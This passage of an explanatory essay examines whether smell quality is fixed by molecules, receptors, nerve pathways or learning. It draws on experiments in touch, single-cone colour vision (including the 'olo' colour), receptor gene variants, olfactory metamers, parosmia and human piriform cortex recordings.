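The sensations were also strongest when the subjects breathed in lightly, as a real smell would be. The ultrasound may therefore have been changing how they perceived faint odours already in the room, much as current in the nose made rose and chocolate less pleasant. Repeating the test with filtered air, naive subjects and a beam that was sometimes off would help settle this. Nobody seems to have published an independent replication. UploadVR's *Researchers Induce Smells With Ultrasound*, which brought the story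 wider attention in April 2026, repeats the original claims without new data.

The biophysicist Luca Turin has long argued that a molecule's smell depends on how its atoms vibrate. In *An amazing discovery*, he suggests that the bulb might be laid out like a keyboard, with slow molecular vibrations at one end and fast ones at the other, and that the ultrasound was pressing the keys directly. He calls this "complete speculation". The ultrasound could not have been imitating the vibrations, because even the slowest on Turin's list, at 600 per centimetre, is about 18 trillion cycles a second, or 60 million times faster than the beam. His idea does not need the two to match, because the beam only has to excite the right cells. But then any orderly layout would explain the result equally well, including the known one, in which each glomerulus belongs to a receptor type.

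### Single nerve fibres from the hand

In touch, researchers can stimulate one nerve fibre at a time and know which kind it is. Ochoa and Torebjörk, and also Vallbo, developed the method in the early 1980s. Watkins, Amante and colleagues (2022) used a recent version in *Slowly‐adapting type II afferents contribute to conscious touch sensation in humans*. They pushed a needle electrode with a tip about five thousandths of a millimetre wide into a nerve at the wrist, then pressed and stretched the skin of the hand until they found the spot that made a single fibre fire. They could tell the fibre's type from how it fired, because fast-adapting fibres respond when pressure changes, while slowly adapting ones keep firing for as long as the pressure lasts. They then sent a tiny current back through the same electrode and asked the person what they felt.

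| Type of fibre | What people feel when it is stimulated |
|---|---|
| Fast-adapting, type I | flutter or tingling in a small spot |
| Fast-adapting, type II | vibration over a larger area |
| Slowly adapting, type I | pressure at a point, like a sharp pencil |
| Slowly adapting, type II | broad, diffuse pressure, like someone else's finger |

The finding in the last row is new. Earlier studies had found no consistent sensation for these fibres, but all 18 that Watkins and colleagues report produced much the same feeling of pressure. Raising the pulse rate usually made the pressure stronger without changing the kind of sensation, although with two fibres in a fingertip it also began to feel like tension on the nail.

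These experiments bypassed the receptors in the skin and delivered similar trains of pulses to every type of fibre, but the quality people reported varied with the type of fibre stimulated. No other experiments on people come as close to demonstrating a labelled line.

The selection of fibres makes this evidence somewhat weaker than it looks, however. A current may excite a neighbouring fibre instead, so the researchers kept a result only if the sensation was in the right place and of the right general kind, steady for a slowly adapting fibre and rhythmic for a fast-adapting one. About 44 per cent passed in the series that tested every fibre found. The difference between pressure and flutter was therefore partly a result of this rule. The difference between the two slowly adapting types was not, since both had to feel steady. People still described one as a point or a pinch and the other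 as a squeeze. These sensations differ partly in the size of the area, but the descriptions suggest that they differ in other ways too.

When the current excites many fibres together, people usually feel something like an electric shock rather than an ordinary touch. An electrode that excites thousands of fibres in the olfactory bulb may likewise produce a sensation unlike any ordinary smell. Some qualities of touch may also need a pattern across several fibres. The broad-pressure fibres probably help to signal the position of the fingers, but none of the 18 made a finger seem to move when stimulated. An earlier study had occasionally produced a feeling of joint movement.

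Stimulating the brain directly can also produce specific sensations, without involving the nerve fibre. In 2025, *Conveying tactile object characteristics through customized intracortical microstimulation* described three men with paralysed limbs who had electrodes in the part of the cortex that handles touch. The men adjusted the stimulation, without knowing the settings, until it felt right for a virtual object on a screen. Later, without seeing the objects, they could match the sensations to them better than chance. Current in the visual cortex can likewise make blind people see flashes of light. A nerve pathway that produces a particular quality of sensation presumably does so through what it excites in the brain.

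### Single cones in the eye

The three types of cone in the human eye respond best to long (L), middle (M) and short (S) wavelengths. In *The elementary representation of spatial and color vision in the human retina*, Sabesan, Schmidt and colleagues (2016) mapped the cone types in a small part of the retina of two men. They then tracked each man's eye movements and flashed a spot of green light, small enough to fall mostly on one cone, for half a second. The man said whether the spot looked red, green, blue, yellow or white.

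The light always had the same wavelength, but the colour the men saw depended on which cone it hit. Of the flashes they saw across 273 L and M cones, they called 61.8 per cent white, 22.5 per cent red and 15.7 per cent green. Reports of red came mainly from L cones and reports of green mainly from M cones. Stimulating the same cone tended to produce the same answer, even in sessions months apart.

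The pigment in the cone does not fully explain the colour that subjects reported. Of the 174 L cones, 119 mostly produced white when stimulated and 48 mostly produced red, although all 174 carry the same pigment. Cones that produced a colour also tended to occur in small clusters. Sabesan and colleagues infer that some cones feed a pathway for colour and others a pathway for fine black-and-white detail, and that the two pathways separate at the first connection after the cone. If so, cones with the same type of receptor produce different qualities because their signals take different pathways. This is the separation of receptor from nerve line that the mouse and worm experiments were designed to achieve, but here the subjects could report what they saw.

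The lines do not have fixed labels, though. The brain normally works out colour by comparing cones of different types. In *The spectral identity of foveal cones is preserved in hue perception*, Schmidt, Boehm and colleagues (2018) tested three people and again found that hue followed cone type. They suggest that when only one cone responds, the brain uses past experience to estimate how the others would have responded. Sabesan's team also takes its results to support the idea that the brain learns which cones are L and which are M. If so, the labels are learned, which would give the association view some support even at the very start of the visual pathway.

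The colour a person sees when one cone is stimulated also depends on the rest of the retina. *Sensations from a single M-cone depend on the activity of surrounding S-cones* reports that a flash on the same M cone looks green against some backgrounds and blue against others. Schmidt, Boehm and colleagues (2019), in *Spatial summation of individual cones in human color vision*, stimulated two cones together and found that the colour was roughly the average of the colours each produced alone. Odours in a mixture do not combine by such a simple rule.

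### A colour outside the normal range

Any ordinary light that excites the M cones also excites the L cones, the S cones or both, because the range of wavelengths M cones respond to overlaps completely with the ranges of the other two. Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025), in *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, got round this by aiming light at chosen cells. They mapped between 1,000 and 2,000 cones in each person's eye, followed the eye's movements and fired about 100,000 tiny laser pulses a second at the M cones. The person saw a small square of colour, about as wide as a fingernail at arm's length, slightly to one side of where they were looking. The team called the colour "olo".

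Five people took part, three of whom were co-authors. They described olo as teal or blue-green and rated its saturation 4 out of 4. They rated the most similar colours from a laser of nearly a single wavelength 2.9 on average. These ratings could reflect excitement about a new colour, so the main evidence comes from a matching test.

In the test, the person saw olo and an adjustable colour in turn and tried to match the second to the first. If olo had been an ordinary colour, some setting would have matched it. No setting did until they made olo paler by adding white light. It then matched a single-wavelength light, and those are the most saturated colours that ordinary light can produce.

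An example with invented numbers shows why this puts olo outside the normal range. Suppose a teal laser produces responses of 5, 8 and 2 in the L, M and S cones, and olo matches it once the person adds white light that contributes 1 to each. Olo alone must then produce 4, 7 and 1. The M cones supply 58 per cent of olo's total response (7/12), compared with 53 per cent of the laser's (8/15).

The subjects made 222 matches in all, including matches to other colours. As a control, the researchers sometimes shifted each pulse so that it landed two cones away from its target. The subjects then saw only the ordinary colour of the laser. In another test, people could tell which way a red line was tilted on an olo background, but with the shifted pulses they could only guess.

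The team estimated that only a third of the light the cones absorbed went to the intended cones, and the rest leaked into their neighbours. The olo that people saw therefore came from activity only partly confined to M cones, and nobody knows what pure M-cone activity would look like.

In this experiment, the team could make a single green laser look orange, yellow, green or blue-green by aiming it at different mixtures of L and M cones. The wavelength, pigments and wiring stayed the same, and the colour people reported changed only with the pattern of activity across the cones.

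This is hard to explain if each type of cone has one fixed quality. In Sabesan's experiment, most M cones produced white when stimulated individually, so their activity does not carry a blue-green quality wherever it occurs. This counts against the idea that olo is simply the M cone's own colour, unmixed with others. Quality-space theory explains olo better, because it treats the colour as a position just beyond teal, which is roughly where the subjects put it.

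Olo is also hard to explain on the association view. Nobody had experienced this pattern before, so nobody could have learned to associate anything with it, yet people immediately saw a definite colour. A defender could reply that olo acquired its associations from teal, which everyone has seen. That is plausible, but it means that the brain already treated the two patterns as similar, and that similarity then explains much of why olo looks the way it does.

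The same reply applies to the artificial smells. People who smelled onion or coffee during stimulation had presumably smelled the real thing before, so the current may have revived a quality that depended on earlier learning. Stimulation shows that the molecule does not have to be present, or the receptor active, at the time, but it cannot show that they were never needed unless someone unable to smell since birth reports a smell.

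An olfactory version of olo should be possible. Most odorants excite several receptor types, so few people, if any, have ever smelled the activity of one type by itself. An electrode that could excite a single human glomerulus might produce a smell that no molecule has. The person might still call it "burnt" or "fruity" for want of a better word, as Fong's subjects called olo "teal". To find out whether the smell was new, researchers would need a matching test like Fong's, in which the person tried to match it by adjusting a mixture of real odorants.

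## Natural differences between people: receptor genes and damaged wiring

Nobody has yet activated a single human glomerulus, but genetic variation often comes close to disabling one. *From musk to body odor* (Li, Kamarck and colleagues, 2022) reports that, on average, about 30 per cent of odorant receptor gene copies differ in function between any two people. When two people sniff the same molecule, one of the receptors that detect it may therefore work in only one of them.

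### Androstenone

Androstenone is a steroid found in sweat, urine and the meat of male pigs. Some people say it smells of stale urine, some find it sweet and floral, and others smell nothing. In *Genetic variation in a human odorant receptor alters perception* (2007), Keller, Zhuang and colleagues traced part of this variation to one receptor. They put 337 human receptors into cultured cells, one type at a time, and added androstenone. OR7D4 responded most strongly. It also responded to a closely related steroid, but to none of 64 other odorants. A common variant called WM, which differs from the usual RT form in two amino acids, hardly responded.

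Nearly 400 New Yorkers then rated the strength and pleasantness of 66 odorants, including the two steroids. People with one RT and one WM copy of the gene found both steroids weaker and less unpleasant than people with two RT copies. The two groups' intensity ratings for the other 64 odorants did not differ. A few people had a rarer form that was more responsive than RT in the cultured cells, and they tended to find the steroids stronger and more unpleasant. *Nose thyself* (Zhang and Firestein, 2007) reports that OR7D4 genotype explained 39 per cent of the variation in how strong people found the steroids and 19 per cent of the variation in how pleasant they found them.

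The evidence for a change in quality is weaker. The participants also described androstenone by choosing from 146 words. Those with one WM copy chose "sickening" less often and "vanilla" more often. Rockefeller University's *Gene determines whether male body odor smells pleasant* says that androstenone has a vanilla scent for people with this genotype who can smell it. But "sickening" describes how unpleasant a smell is rather than its quality, and only four of the 74 commonly used descriptors differed between the groups. Two of those four differences were in descriptions of vanillin, which OR7D4 does not seem to detect, so part of the difference may come from how the two groups happened to use words.

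OR7D4 also cannot be the whole explanation, because some people with two WM copies could smell androstenone and some with two RT copies could not. When Li and colleagues tested 1,000 Han Chinese participants, the same variants explained only 2.5 per cent of the variation in intensity. According to *Olfactory training in specific anosmia to androstenone*, estimates of how many people cannot smell it range from 1.8 to 75 per cent, depending on the test and the criteria. In 1989 Charles Wysocki and others had 20 people who could not smell androstenone sniff it regularly for several weeks, and ten of them began to smell it.

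### Beta-ionone

The clearest case of a single receptor gene affecting smell involves beta-ionone, a compound that gives violets their scent and also occurs in raspberries, tomatoes and some wines. *A Mendelian trait for olfactory sensitivity affects odor experience and food selection* (Jaeger et al., 2013) tested nearly 200 people and showed that one amino acid in the receptor OR5A1 accounts for more than 96 per cent of the variation in people's sensitivity to beta-ionone. Those with a working copy of the gene could detect it at about a hundredth of the concentration that the others needed.

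The two groups also described the smell differently. Sensitive people called food and drink containing beta-ionone "fragrant" and "floral", whereas others noticed something pungent or sour, according to Plant & Food Research's *The genetics of smell* (2013). One receptor seems to change the quality of the smell, but the dose complicates this interpretation. Suppose that weak beta-ionone excites only OR5A1 and that strong beta-ionone also excites a few receptors that bind it poorly. At the weak dose, a person without working OR5A1 would smell nothing. At the strong dose, only the receptors that bind it poorly would respond in that person, while a sensitive person would have the same responses plus a strong one from OR5A1. The two people would then differ in both the amount and the pattern of receptor activity.

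A follow-up study by Jaeger, Reinbach and colleagues, *Sensory characterisation of food and beverage stimuli containing β-ionone*, gives some reason to take this seriously. It tested a trained panel of 12 and two larger groups of 104 and 158 people. People in all three groups reported notes such as "sour", "soap" and "woody", and how often they did so depended on the concentration of beta-ionone as well as on their genotype. The concentration at which beta-ionone began to smell floral also depended on whether it was in apple, raspberry or orange flavour.

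Razafindrazaka, Pereda-Loth and colleagues (2021), in *African Gene Flow Reduces Beta-Ionone Anosmia/Hyposmia Prevalence in Admixed Malagasy Populations*, gave 235 students in Madagascar a very strong beta-ionone solution and asked them to describe its smell in their own words. On a seven-point scale, the 97 students with no working copy of OR5A1 rated its intensity 3.2, compared with 4.1 for those with one working copy and 4.4 for those with two. They also found it less pleasant and less familiar. But students with no working copies and those with two most often used the same general words: "medicine", "perfume" and "flower". Students with one working copy said "rose" more often than those with none. The groups' descriptions of the smell's quality differed much less than the food studies suggest.

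Some of the 97 may have smelled nothing and offered a plausible guess. In a later test at a tenth of the concentration, three-quarters of this group failed to pick the one scented vial out of four, as expected from guessing. A better comparison would be to adjust the dose until beta-ionone seemed equally strong to both groups, and then ask participants which of several other smells it most resembled.

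### Intensity and quality

These two receptors are not unusual. Monell Center's *Do You Smell What I Smell?* (2019) describes a survey by Casey Trimmer, Joel Mainland and others, who sequenced the odorant receptor genes of 332 people and had them rate nearly 70 odours. A change in one receptor was often enough to alter the ratings, although many researchers had expected an odorant's other receptors to make up for the loss. For example, people with a less functional version of OR11A1 found 2-ethylfenchol, which contributes to the earthy flavour of beetroot, less intense. The participants rated only intensity and pleasantness, so the survey does not show how often a receptor variant changes what an odour smells like.

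Li and colleagues also asked about intensity and pleasantness, and tested some of their results in a second group of about 360 New Yorkers. The table compares their results with those of the studies that recorded descriptions. Galaxolide is a synthetic musk used in perfumes, and 3M2H is a main component of underarm odour.

| Receptor and odorant | Study | Effect on intensity | Effect on pleasantness | Effect on description |
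|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR7D4, androstenone | Keller and colleagues | explained 39% of variation | explained 19% | small |
| OR7D4, androstenone | Li and colleagues | 2.5% in Han Chinese | yes | not measured |
| OR5A1, beta-ionone | Li and colleagues | 22% and 32% in the two groups | clear only in New York | not measured |
| OR5A1, beta-ionone | Razafindrazaka and colleagues | about 1 point out of 7 | yes | small |
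| OR4D6, Galaxolide | Li and colleagues | 13% and 8% | none found | not measured |
| OR51B2, 3M2H | Li and colleagues | 4% and 10% | none found | not measured |

In Li's study, every variant linked to pleasantness was also linked to intensity. People may therefore like androstenone better because it seems fainter to them, even if its quality is the same, just as a faint smell of manure bothers people less than a strong one.

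The result for 3M2H is a reason not to rely too much on tests in cultured cells. In those tests, the usual form of OR51B2 responded to 3M2H and the variant did not, yet people with the variant found the odour stronger.

All these studies held the odorant constant, compared people with different receptor proteins and collected ratings or descriptions. They show that a single receptor can considerably affect how strong an odour seems. Only a few tested whether it also changes the odour's quality, and the changes they found were small or hard to separate from intensity.

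### One receptor, one quality?

Another approach is to keep the receptor the same and vary the molecule. In *Evidence of elemental encoding at the olfactory periphery*, an April 2025 preprint, Raps, Pierce and colleagues report that chemicals that strongly activate the same receptor share a consistent smell quality, even when their structures differ. They compare this to a labelled line. They also report that activating receptors in simple combinations can produce something like a sum of the separate qualities.

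If this holds for many receptors, it is the best human evidence so far for labelled lines in smell. The chemicals' potency matters because a potent activator can excite its receptor at a dose too low to excite many others, so the person smells something closer to the quality of that one line alone. In recordings from mice, many glomeruli respond to surprisingly few odorants at low concentrations, which fits this idea.

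The result would still need a control. Two chemically very different molecules can share the feature that lets them fit a particular receptor, and that feature might also let both fit other receptors. Their common smell could then come from this combination of receptors rather than from the one under study. To rule this out, researchers would have to test each chemical on every human receptor, or find people who lack the receptor under study and see whether the shared quality disappears for them.

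The claim about sums is also hard to interpret. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Stable olfactory receptor activation across odor complexity*, found that the receptor response to most mixtures is roughly the sum of the responses to their ingredients, although some receptors are suppressed or respond only to the mixture. But even when receptor responses add up, the perceived qualities may not. Indole's faecal smell, for example, disappears in coffee. Perhaps qualities add when two or three lines are active and blend when there are dozens.

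Musks don't fit any simple pairing of receptors and qualities. Li and colleagues describe five chemical classes of musk that all smell sweet, warm and powdery. People who cannot smell one musk can often smell others, which suggests that musks don't all depend on a single receptor. In Li's study, nearly everyone with two copies of a certain variant of the OR4D6 receptor gene could not smell Galaxolide. Another receptor, OR5AN1, responds to several musks but not to Galaxolide. At least two receptors therefore seem to lead to much the same quality.

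A quality that several receptors can produce, such as musk, does not depend on the shape of any one of them. Labelled lines could still explain it if several lines carry the label "musk", or if the lines join further along the pathway. If they join, the quality is fixed after that point.

### Different mixtures that smell the same

In colour vision, metamers are lights with different wavelengths that look identical. In 2020 Aharon Ravia, Noam Sobel and others reported the first deliberately designed metamers in smell. They began with almost 50,000 ratings by 199 people of how similar two mixtures smelled. They used these to refine a formula that gives each molecule 21 numbers describing its physical and chemical features. A mixture's numbers are the sums of its ingredients' numbers, and the predicted difference between two mixtures is the angle between their lists, treated as vectors.

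Mixtures with no ingredients in common can match, as a simplified example with two features and invented numbers shows. If molecules A and B have the values (3, 1) and (1, 3), their mixture has (4, 4). If C and D have (5, 2) and (2, 5), their mixture has (7, 7). Both lists point in the same direction, so the angle between them is zero and the formula predicts that the mixtures smell alike. In the real tests, people found it very hard to distinguish mixtures less than 0.05 radians (about three degrees) apart. Using that limit, the team made pairs of mixtures that shared no ingredients and smelled the same.

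The metamers are strong evidence that the molecule does not fix a smell's quality. It is unclear whether they are also evidence against the receptor, because the team did not measure the receptors' responses. Metameric colours look the same because they excite the three types of cone equally. Metameric smells may likewise produce the same pattern of activity across the receptors, or they may produce different patterns that the brain treats alike. Only the second possibility would show that quality is fixed after the receptors.

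Smell may have fewer dimensions than there are receptor types, which is one reason to suspect some convergence in the brain. *The primacy model and the structure of olfactory space* cites work in which fewer than ten dimensions accounted for more than 80 per cent of the variation in people's odour judgements. If smells vary along so few dimensions but people have some 350 receptor types, many different receptor patterns must produce similar smells. However, the number of dimensions found also depends on which odours and words the researchers chose.

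Sorting odorants by their effect on cells produces different groups from sorting them by chemistry. Erwan Poivet, Stuart Firestein and others exposed sensory cells from mice to acetophenone and molecules with altered rings. The cells' responses depended mainly on how much of the molecule's surface was polar, rather than on the size and make-up of the ring, which a chemist would have expected to matter most. The study measured only neural activity, so it cannot show that these groupings match how people experience the odours.

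In a small study from November 2026, *Sensory Evaluation of a Receptor-Guided Mixture*, Ogami, Hattori and Fukutani tried to copy a smell by copying the pattern of receptors it activates. Methyl eugenol has a spicy, clove-like smell but is probably carcinogenic, so flavour companies would like a substitute. It activates the receptors OR10G7, OR5K1 and OR2J2, whereas its chemical relative eugenol mainly activates OR10G7. The researchers added two other odorants to eugenol to supply the missing responses. Six panellists each made the comparison twice, and in 11 of the 12 trials the mixture seemed closer to methyl eugenol than eugenol alone did, though it was not a complete match.

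The team had already adjusted the proportions by smell to match the target as closely as possible, so the panel's agreement is not surprising. Researchers could test the idea properly by choosing ingredients for a second mixture without receptor data and adjusting it by smell to the same extent. If the receptor-guided mixture still came closer to the target, that would be good evidence that the receptor pattern determines much of a smell's quality.

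### Why the genetic evidence cannot separate protein from pathway

When someone inherits a version of OR5A1 that barely responds to beta-ionone, the receptor is different, but its nerve pathway also carries little or no signal when they smell violets. Each explanation predicts that violets will smell weaker or different, so this case can't distinguish between them. Raps's result has the same problem, because all the chemicals that activate one receptor also activate its glomeruli.

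A correlation could separate the effect of the receptor from that of the nerve pathway only if some people had an unusual receptor with the usual pathway, or the reverse. Genetic differences alone probably provide few clear examples, because the receptor also helps to guide the nerve fibre, so a variant may slightly change the wiring too. Nobody can yet see individual glomeruli in a living person to check.

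Part of the difference could also arise further along the pathway, through learning. Someone born without a working OR5A1 grows up with different experiences of raspberries and violets. Razafindrazaka's students with no working copy found beta-ionone less familiar, and familiarity could well affect how pleasant it seemed and which words they chose. The receptor gene would still be the original cause of the difference.

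### Coffee after an infection

Damage to the nose sometimes changes how things smell to a person, even though their genes stay the same. In parosmia, familiar odours become distorted, usually into something disgusting. It often follows a viral infection, and it became much more common with COVID-19. Typical triggers include onion, garlic, chocolate, fried meat and coffee. People who have drunk coffee every day for years may find it smells of sewage or burning rubbish.

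In 2022 Jane Parker, Christine Kelly and Simon Gane investigated which of coffee's many odorants cause this. They used a machine that separates coffee vapour into its components and releases them one at a time for 29 people with parosmia to sniff. The team identified 15 trigger molecules. The most common was 2-furanmethanethiol, which smells roasted and coffee-like to most people but revolting to many people with parosmia. Most of the triggers contain sulphur or nitrogen, and people can normally smell them at extremely low concentrations.

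The coffee ingredient 2-furanmethanethiol smelled foul even by itself, so the quality of its smell had changed. This rules out the explanation that coffee smelled foul only because the person could no longer smell its pleasant ingredients, leaving the unpleasant ones exposed.

The usual explanation for parosmia is that the infection kills sensory cells and some fibres from the replacement cells connect to the wrong glomeruli. Parosmia often begins weeks or months after the infection, when regrowth would be under way, and researchers have found misplaced fibres in mice after many sensory cells died at once. If this is what happens in people, parosmia is a natural version of the receptor swap, because the odour molecule and receptor protein stay the same while the signal goes to a different glomerulus.

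Parker's team instead suggests that the cause lies at least partly in the receptors. If, for example, 2-furanmethanethiol normally excites four receptor types and the infection has left only one of them working, the molecule would produce an incomplete pattern and might smell quite different from before. Receptors could be lost in this way without the cells dying. In 2022 Marianna Zazhytska, Stavros Lomvardas and others found that infection with the COVID-19 virus reduced the activity of receptor genes in hamsters and in tissue from people who had died.

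Partial loss more easily explains why so many people share the same triggers, since misplaced fibres might distort different odours in different people. But shared triggers do not rule out misrouting. When only a few sensory cells are working, the most potent odorants will be the first that anyone can smell, wherever the fibres go. Neither explanation fully accounts for the disgust. Electrical stimulation of the bulb also tends to produce foul smells, so the brain may generally treat disordered or incomplete patterns as unpleasant.

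Parker's experiment varied the molecule and compared verbal reports from people with and without parosmia. It did not measure their receptors or wiring, so it cannot show which of the two hypotheses is right. Under both, however, the change happens after the molecule reaches the nose and before any new learning, so years of associating coffee with breakfast do not guarantee that it keeps its smell.

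### Rewiring or relearning

Many people with parosmia improve over months or years. New fibres may reach the right glomeruli and restore the old pattern, or the brain may learn to treat the new pattern as the old smell. The association view would predict the second possibility.

Faulty regrowth can mix the signals from different receptors rather than swap them cleanly. In the three-receptor nose described earlier, coffee is (0.9, 0.2, 0.1) and lavender is (0.1, 0.2, 0.9). If half of the fibres from receptor A now end on line 3, and half of those from receptor C end on line 1, both lines receive the average of 0.9 and 0.1, so coffee and lavender both become (0.5, 0.2, 0.5). No amount of relearning could separate them by smell, because the brain receives the same pattern from both. If someone in this position could later tell them apart again, at least some of the fibres must have reconnected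 to their original lines.

Relearning can achieve more when different odours still produce different patterns. In 1998 Karen Yee and Richard Costanzo trained hamsters to distinguish cinnamon from strawberry, then cut their olfactory nerves. After the fibres regrew, the hamsters could smell again but needed further training to perform the task as well as before. The odours evidently differed enough from what the animals remembered to disrupt the task. The hamsters learned to use the new patterns with practice, but this does not show that cinnamon came to smell as it had before the operation.

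People often try to speed recovery by sniffing a few strong odours every day. If this training works by relearning, it should help most with the odours they practise. If it works by helping fibres regrow correctly, it should also help with other odours that use the same receptors, including ones the person has avoided. Some effects of exposure do reach the brain. In 2002 Joel Mainland and others repeatedly exposed one nostril to androstenone in people who could barely smell it, and the other nostril improved too.

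Parosmia also gives some evidence about whether, and how quickly, association can change a smell's quality. People with parosmia know that the foul smell comes from coffee, and many live with people who drink it, yet the smell can stay disgusting for months. This seems to count against the view that quality follows a pattern's current associations. But disgust is a powerful association, and people who avoid coffee give the new pattern little chance to acquire pleasant ones. A fair test would follow people who keep drinking coffee and ask them how its smell compares with other odours, as well as whether they can now tolerate it.

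### Smelling without visible olfactory bulbs

Tali Weiss, Noam Sobel and others found a more extreme difference in wiring by accident, while scanning the brains of healthy volunteers. Two women had no visible olfactory bulbs but said they could smell normally. In standard tests, reported in 2020, both women could detect, distinguish and name odours. Their judgements of how odours compare with one another were also normal, and odours activated their piriform cortex about as extensively as in other people.

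The team then searched a public collection of brain scans from 1,113 people who had also taken a smell test. About 0.6 per cent of the 606 women had no apparent olfactory bulbs but could still smell. The team found no such case among the men. The condition was more common in left-handed women, at about 4 per cent, although that figure is based on very few people.

The wiring varied while the odorants stayed the same, and the researchers measured behaviour, reports and brain activity. If the brain needs an olfactory bulb of the usual size in the usual place to produce the normal range of smells, these women should not have been able to smell as they did. Their similarity judgements are especially useful because they suggest an ordinary quality space, not just an ability to detect odours.

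However, a scan cannot show that the women have no glomeruli. When researchers removed the olfactory bulbs of newborn mice in the 1970s, the sensory fibres grew into the front of the brain and formed structures like glomeruli. The women may have something similar, or very small bulbs that the scanner could not detect. Fibres with the same receptor could still come together, and the cortex could still receive signals sorted by receptor type. A labelled line depends on what a fibre connects to, so moving all the connections together by a centimetre or two would not remove the labels.

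The women had probably had this arrangement since before birth, which may be why it causes them no trouble. Their brains could have learned from the beginning what each signal meant, or the fibres could have reached suitable targets while the brain was still forming. An adult whose fibres grow to the wrong places after an infection has neither advantage, and remembers how coffee smelled before.

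## Recordings from the brain: does activity follow the molecule or the smell?

In brain scans, odours activated the piriform cortex of the women with no visible olfactory bulbs. Such scans cannot show whether the activity represents the molecule, its smell or some of each, because the molecule and its smell change together in ordinary sniffing.

Researchers therefore look for cases where the molecule and the perceived smell do not change together. Two chemically different odorants may smell alike, people may be unable to tell two forms of a molecule apart, or someone may mistake one odour for another. If activity changes with the molecule while the smell stays the same, it probably belongs to an early stage of processing. Activity that changes only when the smell does is a better candidate for what fixes the quality, though it may also be a by-product of whatever fixes it elsewhere.

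### Lemon and vegetable smells

*Dissociable Codes of Odor Quality and Odorant Structure in Human Piriform Cortex* (Gottfried, Winston and Dolan, 2006) used eight odorants that could be sorted in two ways.

| | Alcohols | Aldehydes |
|---|---|---|
| Lemon-like | geraniol, citronellol | nonanal, undecanal |
| Vegetable-like | 1-octen-3-ol, 3-octanol | trans-2-octenal, trans,trans-2,4-octadienal |

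Sixteen volunteers lay in a brain scanner and sniffed two odorants about four seconds apart. The scanner measured blood flow in small blocks of tissue, each containing many neurons. One block might contain some cells that respond to lemon and others that respond to vegetable, and its total response could be the same for both smells. The team therefore relied on adaptation, the tendency of cells to respond less to something they have just responded to. If the response drops when one lemon-like odorant follows another, some cells in the block must have responded to what the two have in common.

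The back part of the piriform cortex responded less to the second odorant when it smelled like the first, whether or not the two belonged to the same chemical group. The front part responded less when the two belonged to the same chemical group, whether or not they smelled alike. This fits the anatomy, since the front receives most of the direct fibres from the bulb and the back receives more of its input from other cortical cells.

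The team found similar results in 18 other people, using alcohols and aldehydes with chains of four, six, eight or ten carbon atoms. In 15 of the 18, the response at the back fell as the person rated the two odorants more alike. The response at the front again followed the chemical group.

"Structure" in this study mostly means one feature of a molecule, but the first set of odorants also differed in size. The vegetable-like ones all have eight carbon atoms and the lemon-like ones have nine to eleven, so the back of the piriform cortex might have been responding to size. The second experiment makes that less likely, because chain length had no measurable effect in either part of the cortex.

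The team did not measure receptor responses, so an explanation based on the receptors is harder to rule out. Geraniol and nonanal may smell alike because they excite overlapping sets of receptors, and activity in the back of the piriform cortex could simply reflect the pattern of receptor activity. The adaptation might even have begun in the nose. Gottfried and colleagues think this unlikely, because people detected the second odorant just as quickly and accurately when it resembled the first.

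In 2009 James Howard, Gottfried and others compared the fine pattern of activity across each region, a method that does not depend on adaptation. *What Does the Human Olfactory System Do* (Dikeçligil and Gottfried, 2023) reports that patterns at the back of the piriform cortex showed which of four odorants a person was smelling, although the average response did not. Two minty odorants also produced more similar patterns than a minty one and a woody one. Quality-space theory would predict this, but two minty odorants may also excite similar receptors. Seventeen years after the lemon experiment, even Gottfried co-wrote that whether piriform activity reflects quality or structure is "largely open to debate".

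But the receptors are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Bao, Raguet and colleagues (2016), in *The role of piriform associative connections in odor categorization*, gave people baclofen, a drug that weakens the piriform cortex's inputs from other cortical cells. The activity patterns for odours within a category became harder to tell apart than with a placebo. The patterns must therefore depend partly on connections beyond the olfactory bulb.

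### A difference that people cannot smell

Rose oxide comes in two mirror-image forms that most people cannot tell apart. Poletti, Cavazzana and colleagues (2017), in *Indistinguishable odour enantiomers*, asked 19 people nine times to pick the odd one out of three samples. Participants averaged 3.2 correct answers, where guessing would give 3. The team then recorded from an electrode touching the lining of the nose and another on the scalp.

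In the 14 people with usable nasal recordings, one form produced a larger (about 6.4 microvolts versus 3.8) and slower response than the other. The scalp recordings showed no significant difference. In 12 people who smelled the two forms of limonene, which most people can tell apart, the scalp responses differed. The difference between the first two forms seemed to register in the nose and then disappear, along with any difference in smell.

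But the two forms of rose oxide were tested at different concentrations, 0.0275 and 0.02 per cent. One solution was therefore more than a third stronger, which could explain the larger response in the nose. Poletti and colleagues reply that a difference in concentration should have affected the scalp recordings too. That does not follow, because the brain may compensate for small differences in concentration, and people rated the two forms as equally intense.

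A scalp electrode also records the summed activity of a huge number of cells, and two different patterns can have the same sum. The study varied the molecule while the smell stayed the same, and its scalp result therefore shows only that the brain's overall response was similar. Some difference probably does reach the brain, because conditioning can teach people to tell apart mirror-image odorants that they used to confuse. This would be impossible if the signals had become identical on the way.

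### Single neurons in people with epilepsy

Surgeons sometimes place electrodes deep in the brain to find where a patient's seizures begin, and fine wires inside these electrodes can record single cells. In *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain*, Kehl, Mackay and colleagues (2024) recorded 2,416 neurons in 17 such patients, including 277 piriform neurons in nine of them. The patients smelled each of 15 odours and an odourless control eight times, from pens. In half the trials they said whether they liked the odour. In the other half they chose its name from four options, and were right 74 per cent of the time.

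About 40 per cent of the piriform neurons responded differently to different odours. A computer program using 200 of them could identify the odour better than chance from the first 350 milliseconds of activity. With neurons from the hippocampus, which is important for memory, the program needed about 1.1 seconds.

When patients chose the wrong name for an odour, such as "peach" when the pen contained orange, Kehl and colleagues could test whether neural activity matched the odour or the patient's answer. They used a program to predict each from the recordings and compared the accuracy of the two predictions over 1,000 random samples of neurons. In the piriform cortex, predictions of the pen's contents were more accurate in 76 per cent of samples. In the hippocampus, predictions of the patient's answer were more accurate in 69 per cent. In the amygdala, neither prediction was more accurate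 overall, but neurons fired more for odours the patient liked.

This may not contradict the finding that the back of the piriform cortex follows quality, because a patient who calls orange "peach" may have smelled orange as usual and failed to find the word. Piriform activity would then match the odor in the pen even if it represented quality perfectly. The team also could not place the wires precisely enough to compare the front of the piriform cortex with the back.

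In The Transmitter's *Double-duty neurons in primary olfactory cortex*, Thorsten Kahnt, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the study, says that the hippocampus represents "what the person thinks the odor is". Kahnt adds that it is hard to establish what drives the piriform cells because a patient can smell only a few odours in one session.

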